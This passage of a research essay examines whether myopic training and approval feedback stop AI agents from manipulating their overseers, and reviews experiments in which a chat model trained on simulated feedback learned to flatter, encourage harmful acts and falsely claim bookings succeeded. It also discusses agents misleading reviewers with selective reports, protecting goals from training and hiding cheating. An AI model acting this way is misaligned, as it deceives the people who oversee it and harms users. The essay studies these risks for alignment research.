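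The cancellation requires that, given what the agent observes, its random choice today is independent of what it did yesterday. Policy gradients meet this condition because they compare actions within the same situation. Q-learning pooled rewards from different situations, which is how it could sometimes sustain cooperation even with $\gamma = 0$.

An algorithm can also fail even when it uses only the latest day's score. Another commenter on Dai's essay, Ofer, proposed one that keeps an agent unchanged if it meets an episode's goal and otherwise replaces all its parameters with random ones. In the daily dilemma with a pass mark of 10, a defector that starts on a good day earns 11 and survives, but the next day it earns 1 and the algorithm replaces its parameters. An agent that always cooperates passes every day if it starts on a good one, so in the long run the algorithm keeps cooperators.

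Ofer later agreed that this reasoning fails for gradient descent, though it may still hold for evolutionary algorithms. Christiano suggested asking whether a given algorithm is more likely to produce a policy that raises reward in future episodes. Ofer's algorithm clearly is, because only such a policy lasts. Christiano knew of no mechanical way to answer the question in general, so someone has to work through the details of each new training method.

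### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

Carlsmith uses the dilemma to separate two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that designers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot, with reward given at its end. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The two tend to match when designers reset the environment between intuitive episodes or choose episodes with no obvious way to affect each other, as they often do, but simply calling a day an episode does not make them match.

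By definition, the incentivized episode cannot last longer than training. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the episode lasts six months at most. That run could not reward an agent for slowly changing the standards of a whole profession over a decade. But the limit does little to rule out influence on an individual user, whose standards might slip within weeks.

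The two meanings can differ widely in language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so someone might call each prediction an episode. In a transformer, the usual architecture, later predictions draw on the computations behind earlier ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that the gradient from a later error flows back through these connections. Training therefore shapes earlier computations to help with later tokens, even if this makes the current prediction somewhat worse. In informal experiments, the company Conjecture blocked these gradients in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Performance fell minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones, though the essay gives no figures.

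A model trained this way prepares for later text but has no incentive to steer it. The text already exists, so choosing a convenient word now cannot make the next word easier to predict. The essay calls such training consequence-blind, and warns that this description becomes less accurate as models train on text that models have influenced. The description no longer applies at all once developers use reinforcement learning to score a model's own answers, because the first half of an answer then affects the second half.

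### Does the concept make sense?

In a comment on Carlsmith's account, Joe Collman called the concept of the "incentivized episode" confused. Carlsmith had described it as a unit of time and said that, by definition, training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences after it ends. Collman replied that no unit shorter than the whole of training has this property by definition. He argued that we can define which events cause the updates, but that which traits the updates will favour is a separate question. He would therefore prefer the name "incentivizing episode".

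He supports this with an extreme case. Suppose developers had excellent tools for reading a network's internals and rewarded any pattern that showed the model cared about events after some time $t$. Each update would depend only on present facts, but training would clearly push the model to care about later events. According to Collman, whether training encourages a trait depends on how reliably the trait goes along with reward. Similarly, anyone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two they adjust directly.

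Carlsmith had conceded some of this. He describes a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to bring long-term profit, and agrees that it is natural to say such training directly pressures the model towards a long-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because the profit itself never affects the gradients, and he admits that a precise definition could be tricky.

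Collman's criticism doesn't affect the derivation, because the update for an earlier answer has no term for later ratings, whatever we call the episode. But it does weaken what a sceptic can conclude. Training may still favour answers that change the overseer if those answers also tend to earn more immediate reward. The horizon determines which events cause the updates, but we can't tell from it alone which behaviours the updates will strengthen.

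### What lengthens the credited span

Longer tasks are the simplest way for more feedback to count. If the two weeks in the manager example are separate episodes, arguing against testing in the first week earns 3 and careful work earns 5, so training discourages the argument. If both weeks form one episode and training adds up the ratings, arguing first earns 12 in total and careful work throughout earns 10, so training encourages the argument. The people, the ratings and the agent's abilities are the same in both cases.

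An episode's length in hours matters less than what the overseer does during it. An agent that works for a week on code scored only by a test program has no overseer to influence. A ten-minute conversation with five ratings, all credited to the first answer, leaves more room for the incentive. An episode with a single human rating at the end lies in between. It rewards anything the agent said earlier that made the final judgement kinder, including attempts to lower expectations.

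Composer's users, for example, usually react within an hour. That is long enough to talk someone out of asking for tests, but probably too short to change what they expect from software in general. Published estimates of the length of task that AI agents can complete don't show how long training horizons are, because they are based on the time a skilled person would need. An agent might finish an "eight-hour" task in twenty minutes, and its developers might have trained it only on shorter tasks.

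Practical limits also discourage very long episodes. Carlsmith considers a model meant to maximise a company's profit over a year and notes that there isn't time to train it on many year-long attempts. Long spans also make updates noisier, because a rating given much later depends on many things besides the action being credited. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, an essay written around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, considers training in which several copies of a model work on a shared codebase. It predicts that developers will reward each subtask separately, since this gives less noisy feedback on particular actions. If so, the credited span would stay short because developers want training to be efficient.

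A value estimate can extend credit without lengthening any episode. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward from the current situation. An action then gets credit for its immediate reward plus the critic's forecast for the situation that follows:

$$r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1})$$

Designers can set the forecast to zero at the end of an episode, which stops credit at the boundary. They might instead treat the end of a conversation as a pause, because the same user will be back tomorrow. In the daily dilemma, a critic that could see whether yesterday's agent had cooperated would learn to value today 10 points higher if it had. Cooperating would lower immediate reward by 1 point and raise the discounted forecast by $10\gamma$, so training would favour it whenever $\gamma > 0.1$, even though each update would use only one day's reward and a prediction.

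This works only if the critic can detect the change in the overseer. If its input is only the current conversation, a user with lowered standards may look like any other user, and the critic will then make the same forecast for both. A critic with access to the user's history could distinguish them.

Memory across sessions has a more indirect effect, because a developer who wants the agent to write useful notes has to judge them by how well later sessions go. The natural way to do that is to join several sessions into one training episode. A later session's rating would then reinforce everything the agent did in earlier sessions, including anything that made the user easier to please. Applying that rating only to the text of the notes would narrow this effect, but the notes could still record which kinds of flattery worked.

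### Choosing between released versions

Developers also select among whole models. In an example Carlsmith takes from Mark Xu, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft. Ordinary training updates the agents as they play, and the developers keep the one that does best in the final game. This favours an agent that gave up reward in earlier games to play the last one better, even if no gradient rewarded the sacrifice. Carlsmith thinks informal selection, such as researchers choosing the algorithms that work best, is generally so much weaker than gradient descent that he can ignore it when estimating the chance of scheming.

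A rough calculation supports him for product releases. Suppose a company tests eight versions of an assistant on long-standing users and releases the one with the highest ratings. If the versions' ratings are normally distributed, the winner will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If a version's tendency to soften its users has a correlation of 0.2 with its ratings, the winner will on average be about 0.28 standard deviations above the mean in that tendency. The effect builds up over successive releases only if each new version inherits the tendency from the last, through its weights, data or training methods. If the tendency reduces reward within a conversation, gradient descent will push it down again between releases.

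But gradient descent selects only against behavior that lowers immediate reward. An assistant might have two ways of explaining its work that users rate equally, one of which leaves them less inclined to check the next piece. Gradient descent would favor neither, so even weak product selection on long-run ratings could determine which one persists. Product selection is therefore a more plausible source of influence that doesn't reduce immediate reward than of the investments in the daily dilemma, which do.

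Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* states a broader principle, that we should expect AIs to have cognitive patterns that produce behaviour which gets those patterns selected. This applies to any stage where somebody decides what to keep. Frequent releases alone do not make that selection strong. Cursor can release a new Composer every five hours, but each cycle checks one new version against a set of evaluations, and a pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of selection.

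### Shift without an incentive

Training with a perfectly short horizon can still produce an assistant that flatters its users. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and cannot tell them apart. 550 like flattery and 450 like candour, and each rates the kind of answer they like 1 and the other kind 0. Flattering everyone earns an average rating of 0.55, while being candid with everyone earns 0.45, so training on current ratings teaches the assistant to flatter.

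If 10% of the dissatisfied users leave each month, about 127 of the 450 remain after a year, and people who like flattery make up 81% of all users. The average rating rises from 0.55 to 0.81. The remaining users' ratings reinforce flattery more strongly than before, and a successor trained on the same data would start with a user base that had already lost most of its dissatisfied members. No update rewarded a flattering answer for making anyone leave. The result is auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) with the incentive still hidden, much as the simulated news site drifted under recommenders that had no outer loop.

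A far-sighted learner would behave differently only where the shift required accepting lower ratings at first. Suppose instead that 40% of users like flattery and rate it 1, while 60% like candour and rate it 0.7. Flattery then gets an average rating of 0.40 and candour 0.42. Short-horizon training leads to candour, and the average approaches 0.7 as the users who like flattery leave. A learner that maximised the average rating over several years would flatter everyone, accepting an average 0.02 lower at first because it would eventually approach 1.

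Researchers who find that an assistant's users have become easier to please cannot infer that training taught the assistant to change them. They need to look for cases in which it passed up a better rating now for better ratings later. The distinction may not matter much to users who were driven away or grew used to flattery, but it matters more for what developers should expect next. If the drift is only a side effect of seeking current ratings, it follows whatever those ratings reward and will reverse if they change. It gives the assistant no reason to look for new ways to influence people or to hide what it is doing.

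### Goals that outlast the episode

The argument from the policy gradient concerns myopic training, which doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. A system with myopic cognition doesn't care about later consequences or plan for them. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It might learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, which could earn just as much reward in every ten-minute episode. Evolution is a loose parallel, since it has never selected for effects a trillion years from now, yet some people try to have them.

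One reason to expect goals that extend beyond the training horizon is that, as Carlsmith puts it, goals do not come with time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn to care about whether the problem gets solved, with no five-minute limit on that goal. A model might also learn a limit in units other than minutes, such as finishing within 100 clicks, which could take a minute in training and a week in use.

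Training may also discourage a model from pursuing goals beyond its episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter to future mathematicians would score badly, so training would make such letters rarer. In the discussion of his essay, Dai argued that gradient descent should go further. He thought a network probably has parameters that control how far ahead it plans, and he expected training to keep turning them down until the network was fully myopic. Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive AI systems, disagreed. Reinforcement learning applies a discount factor within an episode and none between episodes. If an agent's real-world actions have effects that carry over from one episode to the next, he argued, it might naturally keep applying its usual discount past a boundary that exists only in the training process.

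Both could be right about different training environments. Dai's mechanism works only if caring about the future sometimes lowers the current episode's score. If that never happens, training does not push the model to stop caring about the future. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* says that this conflict is mostly absent from current training, but expects it to become more common as developers train several agents together.

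Developers may also build long-term goals on purpose. *Non-myopia stories* describes a coding agent whose human judge scores each new feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent would score well if it learned to make the same forecast and choose the features with the highest predicted numbers, so short episodes would train it to plan for long-term growth. Approval feedback, in which an overseer judges how good an action looks, can have this effect whenever the overseer relies on such a forecast. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are noisier than real results, so the overseer may not notice which of several long-term goals the training has produced.

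More speculatively, training might lengthen the time horizon of an agent's goal because a longer horizon earns more reward. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an agent that should collect all stamps but cares only about blue ones, and so scores poorly. If it came to care about blue stamps in the far future, it might collect every colour for now to stop training from changing its goal, and so earn more reward. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent can easily produce this change, since each small step has to improve the reward. He compares it to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He does not rule it out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve in a very large network are unreliable.

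An agent that wanted high ratings in all its future conversations would have a reason to make its users more lenient, even though training had never rewarded it for doing so. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* describes such a system, which seeks reward for every copy of itself and might, among other things, try to change an evaluator's behaviour. Trying this would tend to lower the agent's current score, because it wastes effort and a monitor might catch it. Training would then push the agent either to want reward only within the episode, or to keep its wider aims and act on them only when training could no longer change it.

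Assuming near-future systems seek reward at all, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that they want reward only within the episode, 25% that they want reward beyond it and protect that aim from training, and 20% that they want reward beyond it but don't protect that aim. These are one team's guesses, based partly on how models seem to think of themselves. If a model learns from its training text that "it" is everything with its name, it may count a reward in another conversation as its own. The essay also cites Claude Opus 4.6 expressing concern about the end of a conversation, which suggests a narrower sense of self.

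### Evidence of long-term goals

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. High ratings and polite answers therefore can't show whether an agent's goal extends beyond the training episode. To find out, researchers have to create a conflict between present and later reward.

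Carlsmith suggests giving the coin-collecting model a chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode. If it accepts, developers have found the long-term goal and can train against it. The test works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this may refuse to protect its goal, so a refusal from a capable agent is much weaker evidence about its goals than an acceptance.

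An equivalent test for overseers would have the agent choose between the answer a user will rate highest now and a lower-rated one that makes the user more lenient in a separate conversation. Researchers could vary who benefits from the leniency. An agent that chose the lower-rated answer only when copies of itself benefited would appear to care about their reward, while one that chose it whoever benefited might just have a habit of arguing for lower standards. Comparing equally skilled agents, some trained with credit for reward over a short period and others over a long one, would show how much of the behaviour came from the training horizon.

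The evidence so far is thin. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* cites a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. When they asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that detects cheating, it reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly, although nobody would use the classifier on that episode. The model seems to have cared about later episodes, but the essay calls this evidence weak because the model was trained to cheat. The essay also describes confessions, a training method that rewards a model for honestly reporting, in a separate episode, what it did earlier. If a model hid its cheating there, that would be stronger evidence, because it would lose reward in the current episode, and the most likely gain would be that developers left the loophole open for later episodes.

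## Whether judging each action separately prevents manipulation

Training on immediate feedback alone cannot teach an agent to do well on a long task unless that feedback already takes later results into account. Approval feedback, the overseer's judgement of how good an action looks, is meant to do this. Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* made the original case for agents guided by approval. Christiano argued that mistakes in setting up the overseer or the ratings could be serious for an agent that pursues a goal, but that an approval-directed agent would probably handle them gracefully. For example, if the agent turned out smarter than its overseer expected, some of its intelligence would go unused, and developers could fix this by trial and error.

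In 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this kind of training seriously handicaps an agent without clearly making it safer. Three other AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger, defended it, each for a different reason.

An example makes their positions easier to compare. Suppose an agent tests the brakes of a new train and reports to a reviewer every week. It can send a full report or a selective one, which contains only true statements but leaves out some failed tests. One selective report convinces a sceptical reviewer that the brakes are reliable, and the reviewer then rates all later reports more highly. In invented ratings out of 10, the sceptical reviewer gives a full report 6 and a selective one 5, because the selective one seems to lack detail. Once the reviewer trusts the agent, both kinds of report get 9.

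As in the manager example, the result depends on the horizon. If only the current report's rating counts, a full report earns 6 and a selective one earns 5. If all later ratings also count, with a discount factor of 0.5, a selective report followed by ratings of 9 every week is worth 5 + 0.5 × 18 = 14, while full reports to a sceptical reviewer are worth 12. Approval feedback judges each report separately, so it seems to remove the incentive to change the reviewer.

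### Turning approval into reward

Ngo doubted that the two kinds of training differ as much as they seem to. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. He pointed out that an ordinary far-sighted agent would rank actions in the same way if it received this reward:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The reason lies in the optimal value function, $Q^*(s,a)$. This is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

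$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Substituting $M$ for $Q^*$ on the right makes the last term cancel the one that the reward formula subtracts, leaving $M(s,a)$, so $M$ solves the equation. If ratings are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, this solution is unique, and $M$ is therefore the optimal value function for this reward. An agent that maximises the reward over the long run will therefore choose whichever action has the highest approval now.

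In the brake case, the agent's reward is 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 for a full report and 5 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5 for a selective one. Adding the discounted value of the following week brings the totals to 3 + 3 = 6 and 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, which are the original approvals. The formula subtracts in advance everything the agent would gain from a more generous reviewer.

The equivalence therefore does not justify adding up raw approvals, the method that put the selective report ahead by 14 to 12. To apply the conversion, developers would have to know how much more generous the reviewer was about to become. Ngo claimed the equivalence only for training that the agent cannot influence. The example avoids this limit by treating the reviewer's trust as part of the situation, but real developers cannot measure that trust as precisely.

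The algebra does show that the coding agent whose judge forecasts user numbers was not a special case. Whenever an overseer's approvals match the optimal value function of some long-term reward, an agent needs to work out distant consequences to predict those approvals.

Turner objected that the argument can't show that approval is dangerous, because it applies equally to harmless agents. If approvals were assigned at random, the formula would still find a reward that the resulting behaviour maximises, yet an agent that acts at random isn't seeking power. Some sets of approvals also can't be restated as a reward for outcomes alone, since the converted reward may depend on the action as well. Turner concluded that any argument about approval has to be based on how the overseer decides what to approve.

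Shah saw no reason to convert approval into a reward, because approval already shows the agent which action was good and the conversion makes the agent work this out again. Ngo agreed that the conversion alone makes training harder. He thought far-sighted training would help only if overseers used it to correct their earlier judgements after seeing more.

### What an overseer loses by not waiting

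Ngo's example of such a correction is an agent that sends an email. An overseer who gives approval feedback must judge the email immediately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. If the reply is encouraging, the overseer gives a high reward and the training algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email, so the overseer only needs to recognise a good outcome.

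The difference grows with the difficulty of the task. The developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could write a simple rule that rewarded a win. Ngo estimated that the work would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before training the program to play it.

He also considered a compromise, which he called semi-myopic training. The overseer watches everything that happens, then goes back and rates each action separately. The algorithm still never carries credit from one step to another, but the overseer now judges the email after seeing the reply. Ngo found this interesting, though he noted that it makes manipulation possible again. If a series of actions has convinced the overseer that things turned out very well, the overseer will approve of every action in the series, assigning credit just as a far-sighted algorithm would.

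Both effects appear in the brake case. Suppose the reviewer waits three months before rating any of the reports. If the brakes fail on a test track in that time, the reviewer can find the omission and mark the selective report down. But if everything the reviewer learns in those months comes from the agent, the reviewer ends up pleased with the project and rates the first report highly along with the rest. Waiting helps only to the extent that the later evidence comes from a source other than the agent.

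Shah agreed that developers who fear manipulation over a certain number of steps should collect feedback before that many steps have passed. But he disagreed that approval feedback must always come early. He observed that most reinforcement learning algorithms don't use rewards until a stretch of activity is over, so a fair comparison would give the overseer the same information under either method.

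### How approval can pass on a long-term aim

Ngo's main argument is that early feedback doesn't prevent manipulation either, at least if the agent has to be competent. To get a competent agent, the overseer must approve actions based on their likely results. This requires predicting what the agent will do next, and manipulation can enter through that prediction.

He imagines an agent that writes bestselling novels and submits them one paragraph at a time. It has planned a good novel that contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda. No single paragraph could sway anyone, but the overseer judges the first paragraph by working out how the book would continue. That predicted text includes the propaganda, which sways the overseer a little, so the overseer gives the first paragraph a slightly higher mark. Training then reinforces the planning that produced the paragraph.

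Ngo answered the objection that no overseer forecasts a novel in such detail by arguing that forecasts too rough to reproduce the propaganda are also too rough to train an agent for demanding work. For example, an overseer who wants the agent to build a rocket must know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need, or the agent gets no credit for making the right ones. He thought engineering plans generally depend more on exact detail than persuasion does, so forecasts good enough for engineering would also be good enough for persuasion.

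A version of the argument doesn't depend on a detailed forecast. Ngo compared an agent rewarded for each berry it collects with one whose overseer approves of any action expected to lead to more berries. Both learn to do whatever leads to berries, including pursuing resources and influence if those help. The reviewer of the brakes may likewise want the train in service by spring and approve of reports that bring this closer, including those that calm the safety board. After enough such approvals, the agent has learned to write reports that calm the people who read them, including the reviewer. This can happen even though nobody approved of a plan to mislead the reviewer and no report was rewarded for the ratings of later ones.

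This simpler version seems stronger than the novel, because it requires only an overseer who cares about results and doesn't look closely at how the agent gets them. The argument could fail if the reviewer refused on principle to pass any report with missing results, because that reviewer would not teach the lesson, however much they wanted the train in service.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, gives a reason to hope that overseers would reject plans to manipulate them. Following a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, he contrasts an agent that seeks a high evaluation in the future with one that submits its plans to the present overseer for judgment. The first agent would favor a plan to brainwash the overseer, since the brainwashed overseer would be delighted, but the second would not, because the present overseer would be appalled. Similarly, Byrnes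 argues, people who admire an honest friend usually won't trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, even if the trick is sure to work, because they can imagine what the friend would think of it.

The protection depends on the overseer seeing the plan. The reviewer rejects the plan when it is stated as "I will leave out the failures so that you trust me", but nothing in the first selective report reveals it. The reviewer, who sees only a thin but accurate document, gives that report a 5. In the invented figures, the full report still scores one point higher, but a better writer could make the selective one look just as thorough.

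Byrnes raises two further problems that he says he doesn't know how to solve. First, a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so no human could inspect all the plans of even one busy agent. A learned model would have to stand in for the overseer, and its judgments might differ from the overseer's. Second, overseers can't judge plans that depend on ideas they have never heard of.

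### How bad a small mistake can be

Shah's defence allowed for imperfect approvals. He argued that small errors in a reward can favour catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. A simple reward for outcomes tends to favour acquiring power, because power helps to bring about almost any outcome. Approval favours acquiring power only if the overseer thinks it is the right thing to do.

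Shah cited a boat-racing game in which an agent drove in circles because doing so earned automated rewards. A person judging each move would not have approved. Likewise, in the berry example, an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and training would discourage it. Ngo replied that a person who handed out rewards could notice and penalise the same behaviour. Shah largely agreed, but still maintained that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards.

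Ngo and Shah then narrowed their disagreement to whether an overseer can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought that people naturally think in outcomes. Shah thought that they mostly act on habits and rules, and predict consequences only when they face something new. He noted that most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they decide this by adding up results.

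The brake case partly supports each of them. A reviewer can apply the rule "Report every failed test" without forecasting anything, and the rule blocks the selective report before it changes anyone's beliefs. If the reviewer occasionally misses an omission, the agent will learn to be occasionally careless, which is a small error with a small effect. But the reviewer has no such rule for deciding which of 200 possible tests the agent should run next. That decision requires judging consequences, and an agent could shape the reviewer's beliefs just as well by its choice of tests.

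Shah's argument also requires the overseer to be more capable than the agent, as he acknowledged. He hoped to meet this condition with methods that strengthen the overseer. In iterated amplification, a person judges with the help of copies of the model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, and each helps the judge oversee the other. If an agent becomes more capable than an overseer who has this help, Shah did not expect approval feedback to do much better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

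In the brakes example, the reviewer needs a second system that reads the test logs and identifies failures missing from the report. Without one, the reviewer cannot apply even the simple rule, because a report that omits a failure looks like a report from a week when that failure didn't happen.

### Whether separate judgements add up to a plan

Turner's case for approval was that an approval-trained agent would carry out a dangerous plan only if a long series of roughly independent approvals happened to fit together. Such an agent takes each action because the overseer approves of that action, whereas a far-sighted agent chooses every step of a plan to maximise one quantity. Turner thought the approvals could fit together but was not convinced that they would.

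Ngo argued that the approvals are not independent, because the overseer judges every action by whether it will lead to a result the overseer wants. This shared test makes the individual actions fit together into a plan.

How much rides on independence is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent can mislead the reviewer about the brakes only with four selective reports in a row, and that the reviewer prefers a selective report to a full one by mistake 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all four get through with probability

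$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

or once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose each success makes the reviewer more trusting, so that after the first mistake the chance of another is 80%. The probability becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.051$$

or about once in 20. An agent whose reports shape its reviewer's beliefs is close to the worst case for Turner's argument, since influence on the overseer is precisely what ties one judgement to the next. His argument works much better if a different person reads each report, or if the danger lies in actions that leave the overseer's beliefs alone.

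In the discussion, Demski similarly suggested that a useful concept of myopic training should identify training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. Independent noise in separate answers would be tolerable, but not an error that affected many later answers, such as a wrong conclusion about what people value.

Turner also distinguished manipulation from the pursuit of power. An agent might learn to reassure its reviewer without seeking any other influence. Ngo answered that overseers who approve of whatever helps to reach a valuable result will also reward gaining power. But Turner's distinction does little to reduce the danger in the brake example, because reassuring the reviewer is enough to put a faulty train into service.

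### Copying the overseer instead

Hubinger proposed training agents without judging their actions. In imitative amplification, the overseer answers a question with help from copies of the current model. Training then reduces a measured distance between the model's answer and the overseer's. Nobody evaluates the consequences of the model's answer, though the overseer may think hard about the consequences of their own.

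Suppose an experienced engineer writes a weekly report directly from the test logs, and the agent is trained to match it. If the agent writes a selective report, it scores badly because its report differs from the engineer's. Being persuasive doesn't help, because the score doesn't depend on any reader's reaction. Ngo accepted that his argument about manipulation does not apply here in theory, but he doubted that agents trained this way could compete with agents trained in other ways.

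Imitation can still go wrong without any incentive. If the engineer stops reading the logs and relies on the agent's earlier reports, the engineer's own reports will repeat the agent's omissions, and the agent will learn to make them again. This would be auto-induced distributional shift.

Hubinger was concerned about a more deliberate version. A model whose goal was to match the overseer as closely as possible over many episodes, not just the current one, would have a reason to give simpler answers, because they would make its later work easier. A recommender benefits in the same way when its users become more predictable. To avoid this incentive, Hubinger wanted a model with myopic cognition, whose only goal is to match the overseer's answer to the current question.

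His critics asked what in the training would favour such a model over one that had adopted the overseer's goals. Demski saw no significant difference between far-sighted Q-learning and short-sighted imitation of a Q-learner. Hubinger replied that the difference lies inside the model. If the Q-learner had a strange habit, a true imitator would copy it, and a model that pursued the reward for itself would not. The two can therefore behave differently, but training can distinguish them only if the examples include such habits.

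### What remained in dispute

Shah and Ngo agreed throughout that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, and Shah did not count myopic cognition among the method's main benefits. Hubinger cared more about the cognition than the training, and thought that far-sighted training might also produce myopic cognition. Turner realised that he had been thinking of myopic cognition while Ngo was talking about training, which explained part of their disagreement. The rest of the dispute was about whether overseers can approve of actions without forecasting results, whether they can stay ahead of the agent, and whether their mistakes stay separate.

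Hubinger returned to myopic objectives in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021, posted as evhub). In the comments, he agreed that imitating even an idealised overseer, a person who can consult endless copies of themselves, would probably not produce a capable enough system. He said developers would need a more powerful objective that was still myopic. One commenter asked whether any objective that powerful could be myopic. This question resembles Ngo's original complaint that the safe versions of the method may be too weak for the work.

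Turner had once found approval-based methods intriguing because he expected errors in them to do little harm. By 2022 he opposed any design in which the agent itself aims for a high evaluation, though he did not object to using grades in training. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. The second child has a reason to fool his mother. An agent with that motive would look for the report that its reviewer overrates most, even if it cared about only one report. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that can withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. If he is right, Shah's condition that the overseer be more capable than the agent is not enough for agents that want approval.

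Shah replied that giving an agent the right values directly can also go slightly wrong. For example, a child who learns to value difficulty instead of diligence might enrol in ever harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah later helped to turn short-sighted training with far-sighted approval into a working method, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested on language models in *MONA*. He and two of his co-authors acknowledge that the method comes with no guarantee, since every step towards a bad outcome might be the one that looks best to the people judging it.

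## What experiments with language models show

When training raises a language model's ratings, the model may have fooled its overseers or made them easier to please. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the overseers changed and how long after an action its effects still counted toward the model's reward. They also need to know whether real people gave the ratings, because a simulated user can change only in the ways its designers allow.

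### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns from user feedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model from Meta, over repeated rounds on the reactions of simulated users. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10.

After each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which doesn't require pairs of answers to the same question. KTO makes the model more likely to give answers like those in the top conversations and less likely to give answers like those in the bottom ones. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

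The researchers built four environments, in which the model had one or two turns per conversation:

| Environment | Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | 1 | To encourage it |
| Political questions | A user asks about a contested topic and reveals an opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
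| Booking assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | 2 | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or ignore the error |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks and encourage it |

Before training, the model mostly behaved well, although it sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour took hold within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also increased significantly in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and early experiments with a training method other than KTO gave similar results, so the effect was not limited to one model or one training method.

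The one-turn environments are clear cases of exploitation. The therapy-talk users already wanted encouragement when the conversation began. Each user gave one rating, and the next conversation was with someone else. No later rating could reward the model for changing a user, so it learned to say what such users already liked to hear. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They avoided Everitt and colleagues' term, "feedback tampering", because they thought it better suited to deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in a user's values.

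The booking environment is less clear. When the model falsely claims that a booking succeeded, it exploits the user's inability to see the error. But the model also learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who gives up the trip has no failed booking to complain about. Here the model changes what the user wants, though only for one trip and in one conversation.

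### When an answer affects the next rating

In the action advice setting, the model's first answer could affect what the user did before giving the second rating. A separate program estimated how likely the user was to take the harmful step after reading the answer, and the simulation then had the user take it with that probability. Users who took the step had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the model's next answer more highly.

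Training passed this gain back to the first answer because it scored each conversation by its average rating and gave every answer in it the same label. Suppose a balanced answer is rated 7, and the user stays cautious and rates the next answer 6. An encouraging answer is rated only 6, but the user tries the activity, enjoys it and rates the next answer 9. The encouraging conversation averages 7.5 and the balanced one 6.5, so training favours encouragement. If training labelled each answer by its own rating alone, it would favour the balanced answer.

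This environment did reward the model for changing what a user did, which in turn changed how the user rated it later. Of the four environments, it comes closest to rewarding a change in the overseer. But the model changed the user's actions and mood, with no lasting change to the standards they used to judge answers. The benefit also came one turn later in the same conversation, and training never credited an answer with a rating from another conversation.

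The results also don't show that the second rating caused the model to encourage people. Encouragement may also have received a higher immediate rating, as it did in therapy talk. Researchers could test this by training another model in the same environment but labeling each answer by its own rating alone. Any drop in encouragement would show how much the second rating had contributed. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead reliably to better ratings, but suggest that this could still happen with a minority of users, whom a model might learn to identify.

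Williams and colleagues also tried giving credit over as many as ten turns, which in theory should reward slow influence more. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond the level seen with one or two turns. They blame their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. They may be right, but because the training did not work properly, this result is poor evidence either way.

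### Learning which users to target

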